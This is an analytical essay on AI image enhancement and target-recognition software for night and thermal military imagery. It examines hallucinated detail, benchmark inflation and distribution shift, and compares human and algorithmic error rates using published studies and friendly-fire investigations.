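HADAR and TAG start with extra measurements. Software that brightens an ordinary image has only that image to work from, and a theorem called the data processing inequality limits what it can achieve. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, write it as

I(x, y) ≥ I(z, y)

The software computes the enhanced image from the recorded one, so the enhanced image cannot reveal more about the scene, as measured by mutual information, than the recorded image does. An ideal classifier would therefore do at least as well on the recorded image as on the enhanced one.

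A learned model adds outside information to a dark image, but that information comes from other scenes. Suppose the image shows a man holding a thin, blurred object that could equally be a rifle or a hoe. A model trained mostly on pictures of soldiers will tend to draw a rifle. The resulting image may be sharp and give no sign that the object was ambiguous in the original.

Researchers call such plausible but false detail a hallucination. *HalluGen* (2025) presents a dataset for studying it in enhanced brain scans, with 4,350 outputs from 1,450 images and labels marking the false regions. It notes that common measures of image quality often give hallucinated images high scores because they reward sharpness over correctness. The scans cannot tell us the error rate for night vision, but the same problem with scoring applies to night images, so a developer who reports only image quality has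 not shown that the detail is real.

Enhancement can still help a real classifier, which is trained on a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer prove this for a simplified task with two classes. For images of 1,000 numbers each, 100 training examples per class, and classes that an ideal classifier would confuse 2.3% of the time, their formula gives the trained classifier an error rate of about 9%. If processing reduces each image to 100 numbers without losing the difference between the classes, the error rate falls to about 3%. The improvement comes from removing distracting variation, since the processing adds no information about the scene.

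Making a night image look more like daylight helps a detector trained mainly on daylight images because it reduces the difference between the image and the training data, even if some of the new detail is wrong.

### Whether enhancement improves detection

*DarkDriving* (2026) tests image-enhancement software on matching day and night images of the same road scenes. It scores detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall and precision over a range of thresholds. A car detector trained on a large general photo collection scored 0.316 on the unprocessed night images. Only one enhancement method, which had been trained on DarkDriving's paired images, improved that score. A detector fine-tuned on the dataset's daytime images scored 0.166 at night, and the same enhancement method restored its performance.

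The benefit depended on both the detector and the enhancer. An armed force cannot assume that an enhancer that helps one detector will help another, or that one trained on one set of roads will work elsewhere.

Training the detector for the task as well gives better results. *Striving for Faster and Better* (2025) reports an improvement of over 13.2% in detecting faces in dark images when the researchers combined their enhancement method with a fine-tuned face detector. The method's developers made this comparison themselves, and detecting a face is easier than recognising whose it is.

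*Towards Perfection* (2025) includes examples of detection errors in enhanced images. In one, a detector labelled crumpled paper as a cat after each of three methods had brightened a dark photograph, but not after the study's own method had. The developers of that method chose the example, and it does not show whether the other three caused the mistake or merely failed to prevent it.

### Products for armed forces

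Deepnight's software brightens the output of small digital cameras in real time. TechCrunch's *YC grad Deepnight nabs $5.5M for AI night vision software* reports that its founders took the idea from a 2018 research paper and started the company once chips could process 90 frames a second. The software is attractive partly because it can use a $50 smartphone camera, while military goggles cost $13,000 to $30,000. Co-founder Lucas Young says the company showed officials in Washington that its software worked as well as the best goggles.

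The company press release *Picogrid and Deepnight Bring AI-Enabled Digital Night Vision* (Content Engine) claims the software makes a sensor effectively ten times more sensitive. Deepnight's job advertisement *Embedded Software Engineer* says the software works at 0.1 millilux, the light level of an overcast, moonless night.

A tenfold gain is plausible for some scenes. Averaging ten frames reduces random noise about as much as collecting ten times the light. At 90 frames a second, ten frames take 0.11 seconds, during which a vehicle moving at 36 km/h travels 1.1 metres. The software can try to align the frames, but this is harder when they are very noisy. It can also average neighbouring pixels, but this blurs fine detail. Any further improvement must come from patterns the model learned in training.

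The US Army and Air Force began trials of the software in 2025, according to Shephard, but neither the company nor the services appear to have published an error rate. The public evidence does not show how often soldiers using the software miss a person, see one who is not there or mistake a tool for a weapon, or whether they do better with ordinary goggles.

The Ukrainian manufacturer Ukrspecsystems has added similar features to its drone cameras through a software update, described in Militarnyi's *Ukrspecsystems Drone Cameras Receive AI Video Processing Modes*. Operators can choose modes for even lighting, shadows, dusk and fog. The dusk mode lengthens the exposure, which adds blur, and raises the ISO setting, which brightens both the image and its noise. The company appears to have published no detection or error rates for any of the modes.

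The US Army researchers who worked on face recognition in the dark also used a learned model. It turns a thermal image of a face into a synthetic visible-light portrait, which other software can compare with watch-list photographs. A birthmark at the same temperature as the surrounding skin may not appear in the thermal image, so the model can only omit it or guess. A portrait may therefore look realistic but resemble the wrong person. To test for this, researchers need to measure false matches among people whose faces were not in the training data.

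## How people and algorithms perform on night imagery

The case for using software to identify what is in a night image rests partly on human error. People make many mistakes with thermal images of vehicles, even when they are trained, the weather is good and the vehicle is in the middle of the screen. But few researchers have tested software and people on the same images, and the clearest recent result in software's favour comes from a study of towers.

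### How often people misread thermal images

Valeton and Bijl used their thermal recordings from Mourmelon to test human observers as well as range models. An observer saw one vehicle for five seconds and then had to name it as one of six types: two tanks, three armoured personnel carriers and a truck. A guess would be right 17% of the time. The observer also had to say whether he had identified the type, recognised only the class or merely detected a vehicle. This let Valeton and Bijl compare what he could tell when forced to choose with what he would have reported of his own accord.

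An observer's first voluntary report as a vehicle approached from about 4 km was of particular interest, because a gunner might fire on it. Among 11 observers, 75% of first recognitions and 80% of first identifications were correct. Identification is the harder task, but observers often waited until the vehicle was closer before naming its type, which probably explains why the identification score was no lower. Individual recognition scores ranged from 55% to 97%.

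The distance to the vehicle made little difference to these scores. Valeton and Bijl suggest that each observer tolerates a certain risk of being wrong and answers once the risk seems low enough, whether the vehicle is 3 km away or 1 km. The six civilians, all students, got 82% of their first recognitions right, and the five conscripts got 69%. The two groups did equally well when they had to answer, so the conscripts could see as much as the students but answered sooner when given the choice.

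An observer's caution works much like a detector's score threshold. In some runs, observers who had to answer could name the vehicle correctly 70% of the time at more than twice the distance at which they could do so when allowed to stay silent. A commander who asks for early reports will get them at longer range, but with more false alarms. A researcher can shift the human score just as much by changing the instructions.

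The published averages leave out the weakest observers. To stay in the analysis, an observer had to identify more than 70% of vehicles and recognise more than 90% at distances of 1,000 to 1,350 m. Four of the 15 people in one experiment and three of the seven in another failed this test. Valeton and Bijl defend the cut because about 30% of trainees also fail in practical military training. The cut is reasonable for predicting how selected gunners will perform, but the averages overstate what an ordinary soldier could do after the same day of practice.

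In the six cases where the researchers could compare day and night recordings of the same vehicle on the same route, neither time gave better scores overall, though individual vehicles could be easier at one time than the other. The comparison used only four observers and recordings made in good weather, but the result fits the physics of thermal imaging.

The ground behind the vehicle mattered much more. Observers could hardly identify one vehicle at 2,000 m, at 2,600 to 3,000 m or at 3,600 m, but did so easily at 2,400 m and 3,900 m. On a second route, only 60 to 200 m to the side, they easily recognised the same vehicle at almost every distance. Observers who watched the vehicle approach usually kept their earlier answer when it became hard to identify, so their scores varied less than those of observers who saw the positions in random order.

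The observers did not have to search, so the scores do not measure how often people overlook a vehicle or report one that is not there. Software is supposed to prevent these errors because it does not tire.

### What training changes

The US Army issued thermal sights for anti-tank weapons in the 1970s without material to teach soldiers how vehicles look through them. In *CVIPlus*, Dyer and O'Kane describe three experiments with a computer program meant to teach this. The experiments involved 24, 35 and 67 soldiers, who practised on six or eight vehicles and were tested on ten before and after the practice.

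The soldiers' scores on thermal images rose by an average of 34% for the vehicles in the training and 6% for the others, so learning what certain vehicles look like helped little with the rest. In two of the experiments, their average response time to thermal images fell from 15 seconds to 7.7, compared with about 6 seconds for ordinary photographs.

| What the soldiers saw | Vehicles named correctly |
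|---|---|
| Near images, first exercise | 78% |
| Distant images, first exercise | 65% |
| Side views, first exercise | 83% |
| Front and rear views, first exercise | 60% |
| Night images with light and dark reversed, after training on night images | 88% |
| Day images with light and dark reversed, after training on night images | 79% |
| Near images, after training on distant ones | 85% |
| Distant images, after training on near ones | 71% |

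Distribution shift also hurts human performance, and for these soldiers the unfamiliar condition was daylight. They had practised on night images in which hot parts looked white. When hot parts looked black instead, the soldiers had less trouble with images taken at night than with those taken by day, probably because the sun had also changed which parts of the vehicle were hot.

Soldiers confused some friendly vehicles with enemy ones. They mixed up the American M1 tank and the Soviet-designed T-72 in both front and rear views. Even after training, some still mistook the front of a BMP, a Soviet-designed infantry carrier, for the front of an American M2 Bradley, which is the view a gunner has when a vehicle drives towards him.

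Scores also depended on which vehicles the soldiers had to tell apart. In one experiment, soldiers first learned the vehicles two or three at a time and had to name at least 79% or 85% correctly to move on. When all eight vehicles then appeared together, scores ranged from 78% for the M1 to 44% for the ZSU, a Soviet anti-aircraft vehicle. A recognition rate means little unless the tester also reports which vehicles were in the test and how similar they looked.

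The images came from a camera 400 m from the vehicles, and software blurred them to simulate longer distances. The soldiers did not have to cope with haze, movement or an enemy, so these scores probably overstate how well they would do in the field.

O'Kane and O'Connor (1998), in *Strategy for combat vehicle thermal recognition training*, tested a program of the same kind on 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas. It taught them the shapes and positions of vehicles' hot parts, mainly engines and exhausts. Their recognition of combat vehicles improved by a statistically significant amount, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but significance is not a measure of how many mistakes to expect from a trained soldier.

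### Three kinds of fatal mistake

Laboratory scores do not measure how much misread images contribute to deaths in war. Friendly fire caused 35 of the 148 American combat deaths (24%) in the 1991 Gulf War, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress. The percentage was high partly because Iraqi forces killed so few Americans, and it cannot be used to work out how often gunners who fired were wrong.

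American thermal sights in that war were much better than Iraqi ones, and crews could detect and hit vehicles across open desert, but they often could not tell whose vehicles they were hitting. *Task Force 1-41 Infantry* (Hillman, 1993), an officer's account of friendly fire in the war, attributes the problem to weapons that could kill at longer range when ways to identify friendly forces had not improved to match. Major Bill McKean, who managed a US project on combat identification, made the same complaint in *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties* (Garamone, 1999).

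Where the image was not enough, gunners relied on what they believed about where their own units were. When they were wrong, a clear view of a warm vehicle could make the mistake deadlier. Dyer and O'Kane attribute the incidents at night partly to poor training with thermal images, so some of the errors came from misinterpreting the image. Others came from planning and communication. Incidents also happened in daylight, as when missiles from American A-10 aircraft killed nine British soldiers in their armoured vehicles.

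In April 2011 an American Predator drone killed a Marine and a Navy medic near Sangin in Afghanistan. Its infrared camera showed warm human shapes and the flashes of their guns. Video analysts in Indiana noticed that the men were firing away from the other Marines, and wrote that they could not tell who the men were. The drone's pilot and the Marine commanders never learned of the analysts' assessment, according to a Pentagon investigation that the *Los Angeles Times* described later that year. A detector that correctly labelled the shapes "person" would not have shown whose side they were on.

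At night on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. US military investigators concluded that the crew had been looking for a Taliban-held building about 400 m away. The aircraft had moved off its planned orbit because of a suspected missile threat, and its targeting system then directed the crew to an open field. They chose a large building nearby that roughly fitted the description they had received.

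The crew had no difficulty seeing the building and the people walking around it through the gunship's sensors. They misinterpreted what they saw because nothing in the picture identified the building as a hospital. Shortly before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, which had the hospital on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match. Software could have prevented the attack at that point by checking the coordinates against the list, without any machine vision.

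These cases come from investigations of disasters, so they cannot show how often each kind of error occurs. In these cases, a better image, or a better label for an object in it, would have addressed only part of the problem. The strongest argument for recognition software comes from the Gulf War, where a reliable way to tell an M1 from a T-72 at long range could have stopped some crews from firing.

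### People and algorithms on the same images

Weber (2005), in *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, compared how well people and an algorithm detected ground targets in infrared images of natural surroundings. The targets ranged from easy to very difficult. The algorithm, a standard one that the US Army's night-vision laboratory used to judge newer software, detected places that stood out from their background by several measures of contrast.

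Weber compared people and the algorithm using receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves, which show how the share of targets found rises with the number of false alarms as the observer or program becomes less strict. The algorithm found most of the same targets as the people did, but raised many more false alarms at any useful setting. Its confidence also poorly predicted whether it was right, so a user could not remove the mistakes by ignoring low-confidence detections.

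That result is out of date for software, because the algorithm relied on features its designers had chosen, while a modern detector learns its own. Weber's findings about people are less dated. Previous experience was a poor predictor of who would do well, and a majority vote among observers greatly reduced false alarms.

Majority voting can reduce observers' errors. Suppose each of three observers flags 80% of real targets and 10% of other objects, and their errors are independent. At least two of the three will then flag about 90% of the targets but only 3% of the other objects. Real observers gain less because a rock that looks like a tank to one of them will often look like a tank to the others. Even a smaller gain complicates comparisons with software, because "human performance" can mean either one tired soldier or a panel of three analysts, and their error rates may differ a great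 deal.

The most favourable recent result for software comes from *Comparing Human Performance on Target Localization* (Zhang, Martino and colleagues, 2024). The researchers drove around Orlando, Florida, photographing radio masts and other towers with a near-infrared camera and a long-wave infrared (thermal) camera. Eleven people looked at 150 of the images, which contained 145 towers, and clicked on every tower they saw. They had no time limit, and the researchers did not count false alarms.

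The researchers fitted the answers to a type of curve that the US Army uses to predict human performance. For a tower of a given size, the curve gives a 50% chance of detection at 3.38 km in near-infrared images but only 1.37 km in thermal ones. They attribute most of the difference to the humid air. In their model, each kilometre of air transmits 75% of the near-infrared signal, compared with 23% of the thermal signal. However, a near-infrared camera needs daylight for this task.

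The researchers had built the detector in an earlier study by training YOLO v4, a widely used neural network for finding objects, on 264 thermal images. In a test on 90 images, it missed five towers and raised seven false alarms. It did worse on sequences recorded from the moving vehicle, where it missed 49 of 157 towers, or 31%. Most of the missed towers had trees or power cables in front of or behind them.

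Zhang and colleagues conclude that the detector beats people beyond about 1,100 m in thermal images. They drew this conclusion by laying one curve over another:

| | People | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Stills from the test with 11 people | Driving sequences from the earlier study |
| Quantity on the curve | Chance of detection, from the fitted model | Average confidence, with missed towers counted as zero |
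| Backgrounds | Included buildings, trees and poles | Clear sky only |
| False alarms | Not counted | Not counted |

Using average confidence in place of accuracy probably does not favour the detector. Its confidence in a detection cannot exceed 1 and a missed tower counts as zero, so the average cannot be higher than the share of towers found. The choice of backgrounds is a more serious problem, because the detector's curve leaves out the towers among trees and cables, where it made most of its mistakes, while the people's curve comes from cluttered scenes.

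The finding is still plausible for faint objects against a plain background, because a program can use differences in the stored image values that are too small for a person to see on a screen. Zhang and colleagues expect the advantage to be greatest where contrast, rather than fine detail, limits what people can see. They also point out that they trained their detector on little data and that better detectors exist. They cite another group's network that reached 93% accuracy on vehicles 3 to 5 km away in mid-wave infrared, but they report no matching test with people.

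The study does not show whether software sees better than soldiers at night. Its targets were towers, which stand still, stick up into the sky and are not hidden. Its account of the thermal images also allows for heating by the sun, which suggests that the images were taken by day. To compare software with soldiers, researchers would have to give both the same night images of vehicles and people, and count each one's misses and false alarms.

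### What makes a comparison fair

A comparison can favour people or machines even when both are shown identical images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a result that other researchers had interpreted as a basic difference between human and machine vision. Those researchers had cropped or blurred photographs step by step until most people could no longer name the object. At the last step, the share of people who could name it fell by an average of 71 percentage points. Computer programs given the same crops lost only 14 points, which seemed to show that they lacked some skill that people rely on.

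But the crops came from a search for the limits of human recognition. Funke and colleagues repeated the search with a neural network, to find crops at the limits of what the network could recognise. The network's confidence in the correct answer then dropped by 99 points. Their network differed from the earlier programs, so the crops may not explain the whole difference between the two machine figures. The reversal is still a warning for military tests. If analysts choose the night images, they may leave out targets that no analyst noticed, and software that finds such targets gets no credit.

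In their checklist, Funke and colleagues also advise researchers to test whether a result holds under other conditions. In one experiment, people and a network had to tell closed outlines from open ones. The network scored 99.95% and people scored 88%. When Funke and colleagues changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's performance fell almost to the level of guessing in several tests. People scored 91% when the lines were white instead of black. The network had evidently learned something other than the idea of a closed outline, which could not be seen from its original score.

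The rest of the checklist covers how to explain results. Researchers should isolate the feature of a system that they think causes a difference. They should not assume that a method that works is the only one that could, or that a machine that succeeds reasoned as a person would. An army choosing between soldiers and software can leave most of this to scientists, but it does need both to be tested under equal conditions.

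A fair test gives people the viewing time they would have in the field, which may be minutes for an analyst and seconds for a gunner. A network processes a frame once, but a person can look again. Valeton and Bijl gave their observers five seconds. Dyer and O'Kane's soldiers took an average of 15 seconds per thermal image before training, so a five-second limit would have cut many of them off.

The detector in the Florida study was trained on 264 labelled thermal images of the same kind as the test images. For a fair comparison, the human participants should have practised on the same vehicles, sensor and terrain. Developers usually leave their failed networks out of the final comparison, so the tester should also report how many people dropped out of the training or failed it.

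Many detectors analyse each video frame separately. A person in the field can watch a vehicle move, remember how it looked where it was easier to see, and ask where friendly units are. Testing people on still pictures removes these advantages. If the software will analyse single frames in use and the soldier will watch video, the test should give them those same inputs.

*False alarms.* When a test counts only the targets found, an observer can get a perfect score by flagging everything. Suppose a soldier and a detector each search the 10,000 objects from the earlier invented example, 100 of which are targets. The soldier finds 70 targets and flags 2% of the other objects. The detector finds 90 and flags 5%.

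| Invented example | Targets found | Targets missed | False alarms | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 70 | 30 | 198 | 26% |
| Detector | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |

The detector finds 20 more targets than the soldier but raises 297 more false alarms, or about 15 for each extra target. Which is better depends on the consequences of the errors. The detector is better if a miss means that an ambush succeeds and a false alarm means that an analyst looks at the screen again, but the soldier is better if a false alarm can lead to a missile strike. The soldier might also match the detector by being less cautious, so a tester should compare them at several levels of strictness, as Weber did. Without such details, nobody can interpret the widely quoted figures for Maven, 84% for people and 60% for software.

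### People working with recognition software

Armies mostly want software to help soldiers and analysts. Having a person check each report could combine human judgement with a detector that doesn't tire. In the example above, the detector produces 585 reports, of which 90 are correct. If the person rejects 80% of the false alarms and mistakenly rejects 10% of the real targets, 180 reports remain, of which 81 are correct. The share of correct reports rises from 15% to 45%. If the person accepts every report, the share stays at 15%. In both cases, somebody would also have to search the original pictures to find the ten targets that the detector missed.

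The benefit therefore depends on how well people catch the software's errors, which a trial of the software alone cannot measure. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson tested soldiers with such an aid in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* (*Human Factors*, 2016). The soldiers searched a virtual landscape for human figures, by day and at night, with and without software that highlighted possible targets. The highlights helped them detect more figures, especially at night.

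In the same experiment, the software did not label figures as friendly or hostile, but the researchers made it more likely to highlight hostile figures in some runs and friendly ones in others. Soldiers were more likely to call a highlighted figure hostile when the software favored hostile figures than when it favored friendly ones. That is sensible if the bias is real and stays the same. It becomes dangerous if software that has learned to pick out enemy soldiers in one place highlights farmers in another, because the highlight will still look like a reason to suspect them.

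Armed forces appear to have published no trial from 2025 or 2026 that gives soldiers' error rates with and without current recognition software on the same night scenes. Such a trial would need to include images the software gets wrong, and to record separately how often soldiers reject its false alarms, reject real targets it detected, and find targets it missed.

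## Recognition benchmarks when conditions change

Most public evidence on current recognition software comes from benchmarks, fixed collections of images in which people have labelled the objects. Developers train a model on some of the images and score it on others. The best models score close to 100% when the two groups of images are alike, but their scores can fall by half or more when the test images were taken from a different distance or in a different place. Most of these tests do not measure the effect of going from day to night.

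### How a benchmark score is made

A detection counts as correct if it has the right label and its box overlaps enough with the box a person drew. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a distant vehicle fills a box of 10 by 10 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but 3 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 70 pixels and cover 130, so the IoU is 0.54 and the detection passes the common threshold of 0.5. If the error is 4 pixels, the IoU is 0.43, and the detector is scored as having both raised a false alarm and missed the vehicle.

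To get the average precision, developers lower the detector's score threshold step by step and average the precision over all levels of recall. The mean over all classes is the mean average precision (mAP). A detector reaches 100% only if it finds every target and scores each one above every false alarm. Some researchers also average over stricter overlap thresholds, up to 0.95. This lowers the result, so a detector with an mAP of 60% in one paper may be better than one with 80% in another.

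Randomly splitting video frames between training and test sets can inflate these scores. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle travelling at 16 km/h moves only 15 cm from one frame to the next. If developers assign 70% of the frames to training at random, there is a 91% chance that the frame just before or just after any given test frame is in the training set. The model has then been trained on almost the same picture, with the same vehicle at the same angle on the same ground. It can succeed by memorizing that picture, which will not help it with a new video. Developers can avoid this by keeping whole videos, or preferably whole places and dates, out of the training set.

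### The US Army's infrared vehicle images

The US Army's night-vision laboratory has released a large set of infrared videos for developers of target-recognition software. It is known as the DSIAC dataset, after the Defense Systems Information Analysis Center. A mid-wave infrared camera filmed eight military and two civilian vehicles driving in circles in a desert, at distances from 1 to 5 km in steps of 500 m. It filmed each vehicle for a minute at each distance, by day and again at night.

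In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) used four of the vehicles: a T-72 tank, a second Soviet-designed armoured vehicle, an SUV and a pickup truck. They trained an existing detector, YOLOv5, and their modified version, YOLOatr, on images taken at 1.0 to 2.5 km. They then tested both on other images from those distances and on images from 3 km.

| Test images | YOLOv5 (mAP) | YOLOatr (mAP) |
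|---|---|---|
| Same distances as in training, 1.0 to 2.5 km | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| New distance, 3.0 km | 26.3% | 37.7% |

Darkness cannot explain the fall, because the training images and both sets of test images mixed day and night.

The vehicles' smaller size is probably only part of the explanation. A vehicle at 3 km appears five-sixths as tall as one at 2.5 km, and YOLOatr's training included copies of the images shrunk by up to 30%. When Safdar and colleagues trained it on night images from 4 km, it scored 99.4% on other night images from that distance. The vehicles appeared even smaller in those images, but there was still enough information for the detector to label them correctly.

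Some of that information may have come from the background. Safdar and colleagues used 3,600 images of each vehicle, or about six for every second of video if they were evenly spaced. Between one image and the next, the vehicle would have moved about 75 cm and turned by a degree or less. Safdar and colleagues do not say whether they split the images into training and test sets at random. If they did, many test images had near-copies in the training set, and the 99.6% partly reflects memorization. At 3 km, both the distance and the surroundings were new, and they also list the change in surroundings among the likely causes.

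At 3 km, YOLOatr's recall across the four vehicles was 44% and its precision 51%, so it missed more than half the targets and about half its detections were wrong. It scored highest on the T-72, at 62% mAP, compared with 39% on the SUV and 16% on the pickup. Safdar and colleagues attribute the difference to the tank's larger size and stronger heat signature. The pickup's low score matters for the humanitarian claim, but mAP doesn't distinguish overlooking a civilian pickup, which is usually harmless to its driver, from labelling it a T-72, which could be fatal.

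Detecting a vehicle without identifying its type can also become much harder at a new distance. Safdar and colleagues cite results from Cuellar and Mahalanobis (2021) in which the YOLOv3 detector, trained at 4.0 and 4.5 km, scored 96% at those distances but 3.5% at 5 km. YOLOatr scored 73% in the same test. A network designed for moving vehicles in video did best, with 95%, but it had an advantage because every vehicle in the dataset was moving. It would have no motion to detect if a tank were parked. Safdar and colleagues add that such methods assume a steady background, which is often missing in real use.

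In one comparison, detectors scored higher at night than by day. At 5 km, a detector built by Chen and colleagues (2021) scored 99.5% on night images and 85.5% on day images, and YOLOatr scored 99.5% and 88.3%. This difference is plausible for thermal images of a desert, where the sun heats rocks and sand unevenly by day. Both detectors had trained at the same distance used in the test, so the result supports the claim about darkness only for familiar conditions.

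Safdar and colleagues write that recognising vehicles in such images is "a prohibitive task for human vision", but they report no test with people. They also acknowledge that they did not compare accuracy with the false-alarm rate. This matters because the videos were made to show vehicles, while a detector searching real desert would mostly look at places with no vehicles.

### From one infrared dataset to another

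A single dataset usually comes from a few places and cameras, so a stricter test is to train a model on one dataset and test it on another. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Infrared Small Target Detection*, Pang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this with 14 models that look for objects only a few dozen pixels in size and mark each target's pixels instead of drawing a box around it. They trained every model on each of three public datasets in turn and tested it on all three.

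They scored the models from 0 to 1 by multiplying two numbers, one for how well a model locates the targets and one for how well it outlines the targets it has located. Averaging their results over the 14 models gives this table:

| Trained on | Tested on IRSTD1k | Tested on SIRST | Tested on NUDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSTD1k | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| SIRST | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| NUDT | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.73 |

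The columns are more informative than the rows, because all the models in a column are tested on the same images. In every column, the models trained on the matching dataset did best. Training on NUDT instead of SIRST lowered the average score on SIRST from 0.70 to 0.54. Scores within a row also depend on how hard each test set is. Models trained on IRSTD1k did better on SIRST than on IRSTD1k's own test images, probably because the backgrounds in SIRST are mostly sky, while those in IRSTD1k also include woods and buildings.

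The detailed results for one model, RPCANet, trained on IRSTD1k, include a fourth dataset of tiny ships seen from space:

| Test images | Overlap (IoU) | Targets found | Pixels in false targets, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRSTD1k, as in training | 0.608 | 89% | 28 |
| SIRST | 0.543 | 93% | 124 |
| NUDT | 0.291 | 70% | 191 |
| NUDT-SIRST-Sea, ships from space | 0.001 | 30% | 56,667 |

In an image of 256 by 256 pixels, the area wrongly marked as targets grows from about 2 pixels in the first row of the table to about 3,700 in the last. An average ship covers 10 pixels. RPCANet detected 30% of the ships, but some of those hits may be luck because it wrongly marked almost 6% of the image. The ships are an extreme case, since a navy would have no good reason to search for ships from orbit with a model trained on other views. A buyer might more plausibly use the model on images like those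 in NUDT, which look broadly similar to the training set. On NUDT, the model still found most targets, but its overlap score halved.

The model that scores highest on one benchmark may not be the best choice elsewhere. MSHNet had the highest overlap of the 14 models on IRSTD1k, the dataset it was trained on, but ranked sixth on NUDT. Accuracy can also fall when more targets are in view. When Pang and colleagues pasted extra copies of the targets into the IRSTD1k test images, RPCANet's overlap fell from 0.608 to 0.371, although the backgrounds stayed the same. A model that can detect a single aircraft may therefore have trouble with a swarm of drones.

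In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, ran a test closer to military drone work. They trained a detector on infrared images from three drone datasets. It scored 63.3% mAP on new images from the same datasets, 50.8% on a fourth dataset, Kust4K, and 25.6% on a fifth, VTUAV. These scores average over the stricter overlap thresholds, so they are lower than they would be on the measure used for YOLOatr.

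The detector only had to find vehicles, not identify their type. All five datasets used long-wave infrared cameras with the same native resolution, so the fall did not come from a change of waveband or a coarser sensor. But the drones in VTUAV flew at 5 to 20 m, while those in the largest training dataset flew at 80 to 120 m. From the lower height, a vehicle looks larger and shows its side, and the detector had learned mostly from small vehicles seen from high above.

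### Radar and the ground around the target

Synthetic aperture radar needs no daylight, so nightfall should change its images very little, but other changes affect them more than they would a photograph. A vehicle appears as a set of bright points, where corners and flat plates reflect the signal back towards the aircraft. If the vehicle turns a few degrees, a plate may reflect the signal elsewhere and its bright point may disappear.

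The best-known radar benchmark is MSTAR, which comes from a US military research programme of the 1990s. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists it as 14,557 images of ten types of vehicle at 30 cm resolution. Each image is a small crop containing a vehicle, so the software does not have to search for one. In use, a radar system has to scan a wide scene for possible targets, discard those that are natural clutter and then identify the rest. MSTAR scores measure performance only on the last step.

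Researchers test on MSTAR under two sets of conditions:

- *Standard operating conditions* keep the training and test images very similar. Researchers usually train on images for which the radar looked down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees.
- *Extended operating conditions* change something that would vary in war. The radar may look down at a steeper angle, the vehicle may be a different version or have its turret turned, or something may partly hide it.

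Results under standard conditions are now so high that Zhou and colleagues consider the benchmark nearly saturated, meaning it can hardly separate good models from better ones. They report that models trained under standard conditions often do worse under extended ones. One reason they give is that a model may learn patterns that hold only within one dataset.

In MSTAR, one such pattern is the texture of the ground. A tank fills only a few per cent of a typical image, and the rest is mostly soil and vegetation. The programme imaged vehicles of one type largely at the same site, so the same ground texture is a clue to the type in both the training and test images. In *Discovering and Explaining the Noncausality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Weijie Li and colleagues (2023) measured how much each region of an image contributed to a network's answer and found that networks relied partly on the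 background. Like the network in Funke and colleagues' experiment with closed outlines, these models had learned something other than what their scores seemed to show.

A developer can check whether a model relies on the background by erasing the vehicle from each test image. If the model still names the vehicle type more often than chance, it must be using the surroundings. Once deployed, such a model could fail as soon as the enemy parks somewhere else, by day or at night, and its developer could not predict this from the benchmark score. A human analyst would be unlikely to make this mistake, because analysts know that a tank can be parked in any field.

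Newer radar datasets are larger and more varied. ATRNet-STAR, which Zhou and colleagues date to 2026, has 194,324 images of 40 types of vehicle in two radar bands, about 13 times as many images as MSTAR. Its size and variety make it harder for models to memorise and leave them more room to improve, but it still cannot include every vehicle, angle and landscape that an army will meet.

### Night, weather and general-purpose models

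Visible-light detectors are more vulnerable at night than thermal or radar detectors because the light they rely on fades. In the DarkDriving tests, extra training on daytime images of the roads roughly halved a car detector's score at night, probably because it made the detector more dependent on daylight. Developers who improve a model for one condition should therefore retest it in the others.

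The infrared studies above barely test the effects of weather. The DSIAC videos were filmed in a desert, and neither Pang and colleagues nor Eker and colleagues give separate scores for fog, rain or snow. Eker and colleagues also had to match every infrared image to a colour image of the same scene, and they discarded the pairs that their software could not align. Most of these pairs had dark colour images, in which the software found too few matching details. Their training and test sets therefore probably contain too few of the darkest scenes, where infrared has its greatest advantage.

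Armed forces appear to have published no tests of large multimodal models on thermal or low-light images of military targets. These general-purpose systems take both images and text and can answer questions about a picture, so an army might hope to use one instead of training a special detector. Good results on ordinary photographs are weak evidence of how well they would work on thermal images because, as Eker and colleagues point out, large vision models were trained on far fewer infrared images.

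Results with smaller models also suggest caution. Safdar and colleagues found that a network first trained on ordinary colour photographs learned faster from infrared images but did slightly worse than one trained on them from scratch. Zhou and colleagues make a similar point about radar, where features learned from photographs may not capture how a target scatters radio waves. Today's largest models have learned from far more data, so they may transfer better, but someone would have to test that on night imagery.

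### How much the remedies recover

The simplest remedy is to train on real images from the place where the detector will work. In the TNO study, this raised the score from 50.8% to 67.5% on Kust4K and from 25.6% to 52.3% on VTUAV, the latter with only about 1,000 labelled infrared images. None of the data added in the study lowered scores on the original datasets by more than 0.4 points, and the real infrared images raised them slightly.

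An army often has no infrared images of a new area, but may have colour ones. Eker and colleagues therefore used image generators to turn labelled colour images from each new dataset into artificial infrared images. The best generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5, used an add-on called ControlNet to keep the layout of the colour image, so roads and vehicles stayed in place and the original labels still fitted. The researchers also tried adding the colour images unchanged or converted to grey.

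| Images added to the training set | Kust4K (mAP) | VTUAV (mAP) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8% | 25.6% |
| Colour images | 57.1% | 30.1% |
| Same images in grey | 59.3% | 33.7% |
| Images translated into infrared, three versions of each | 60.1% | 38.4% |
| Grey images and one translated version of each | 62.4% | 40.2% |
| Real infrared images | 67.5% | 52.3% |

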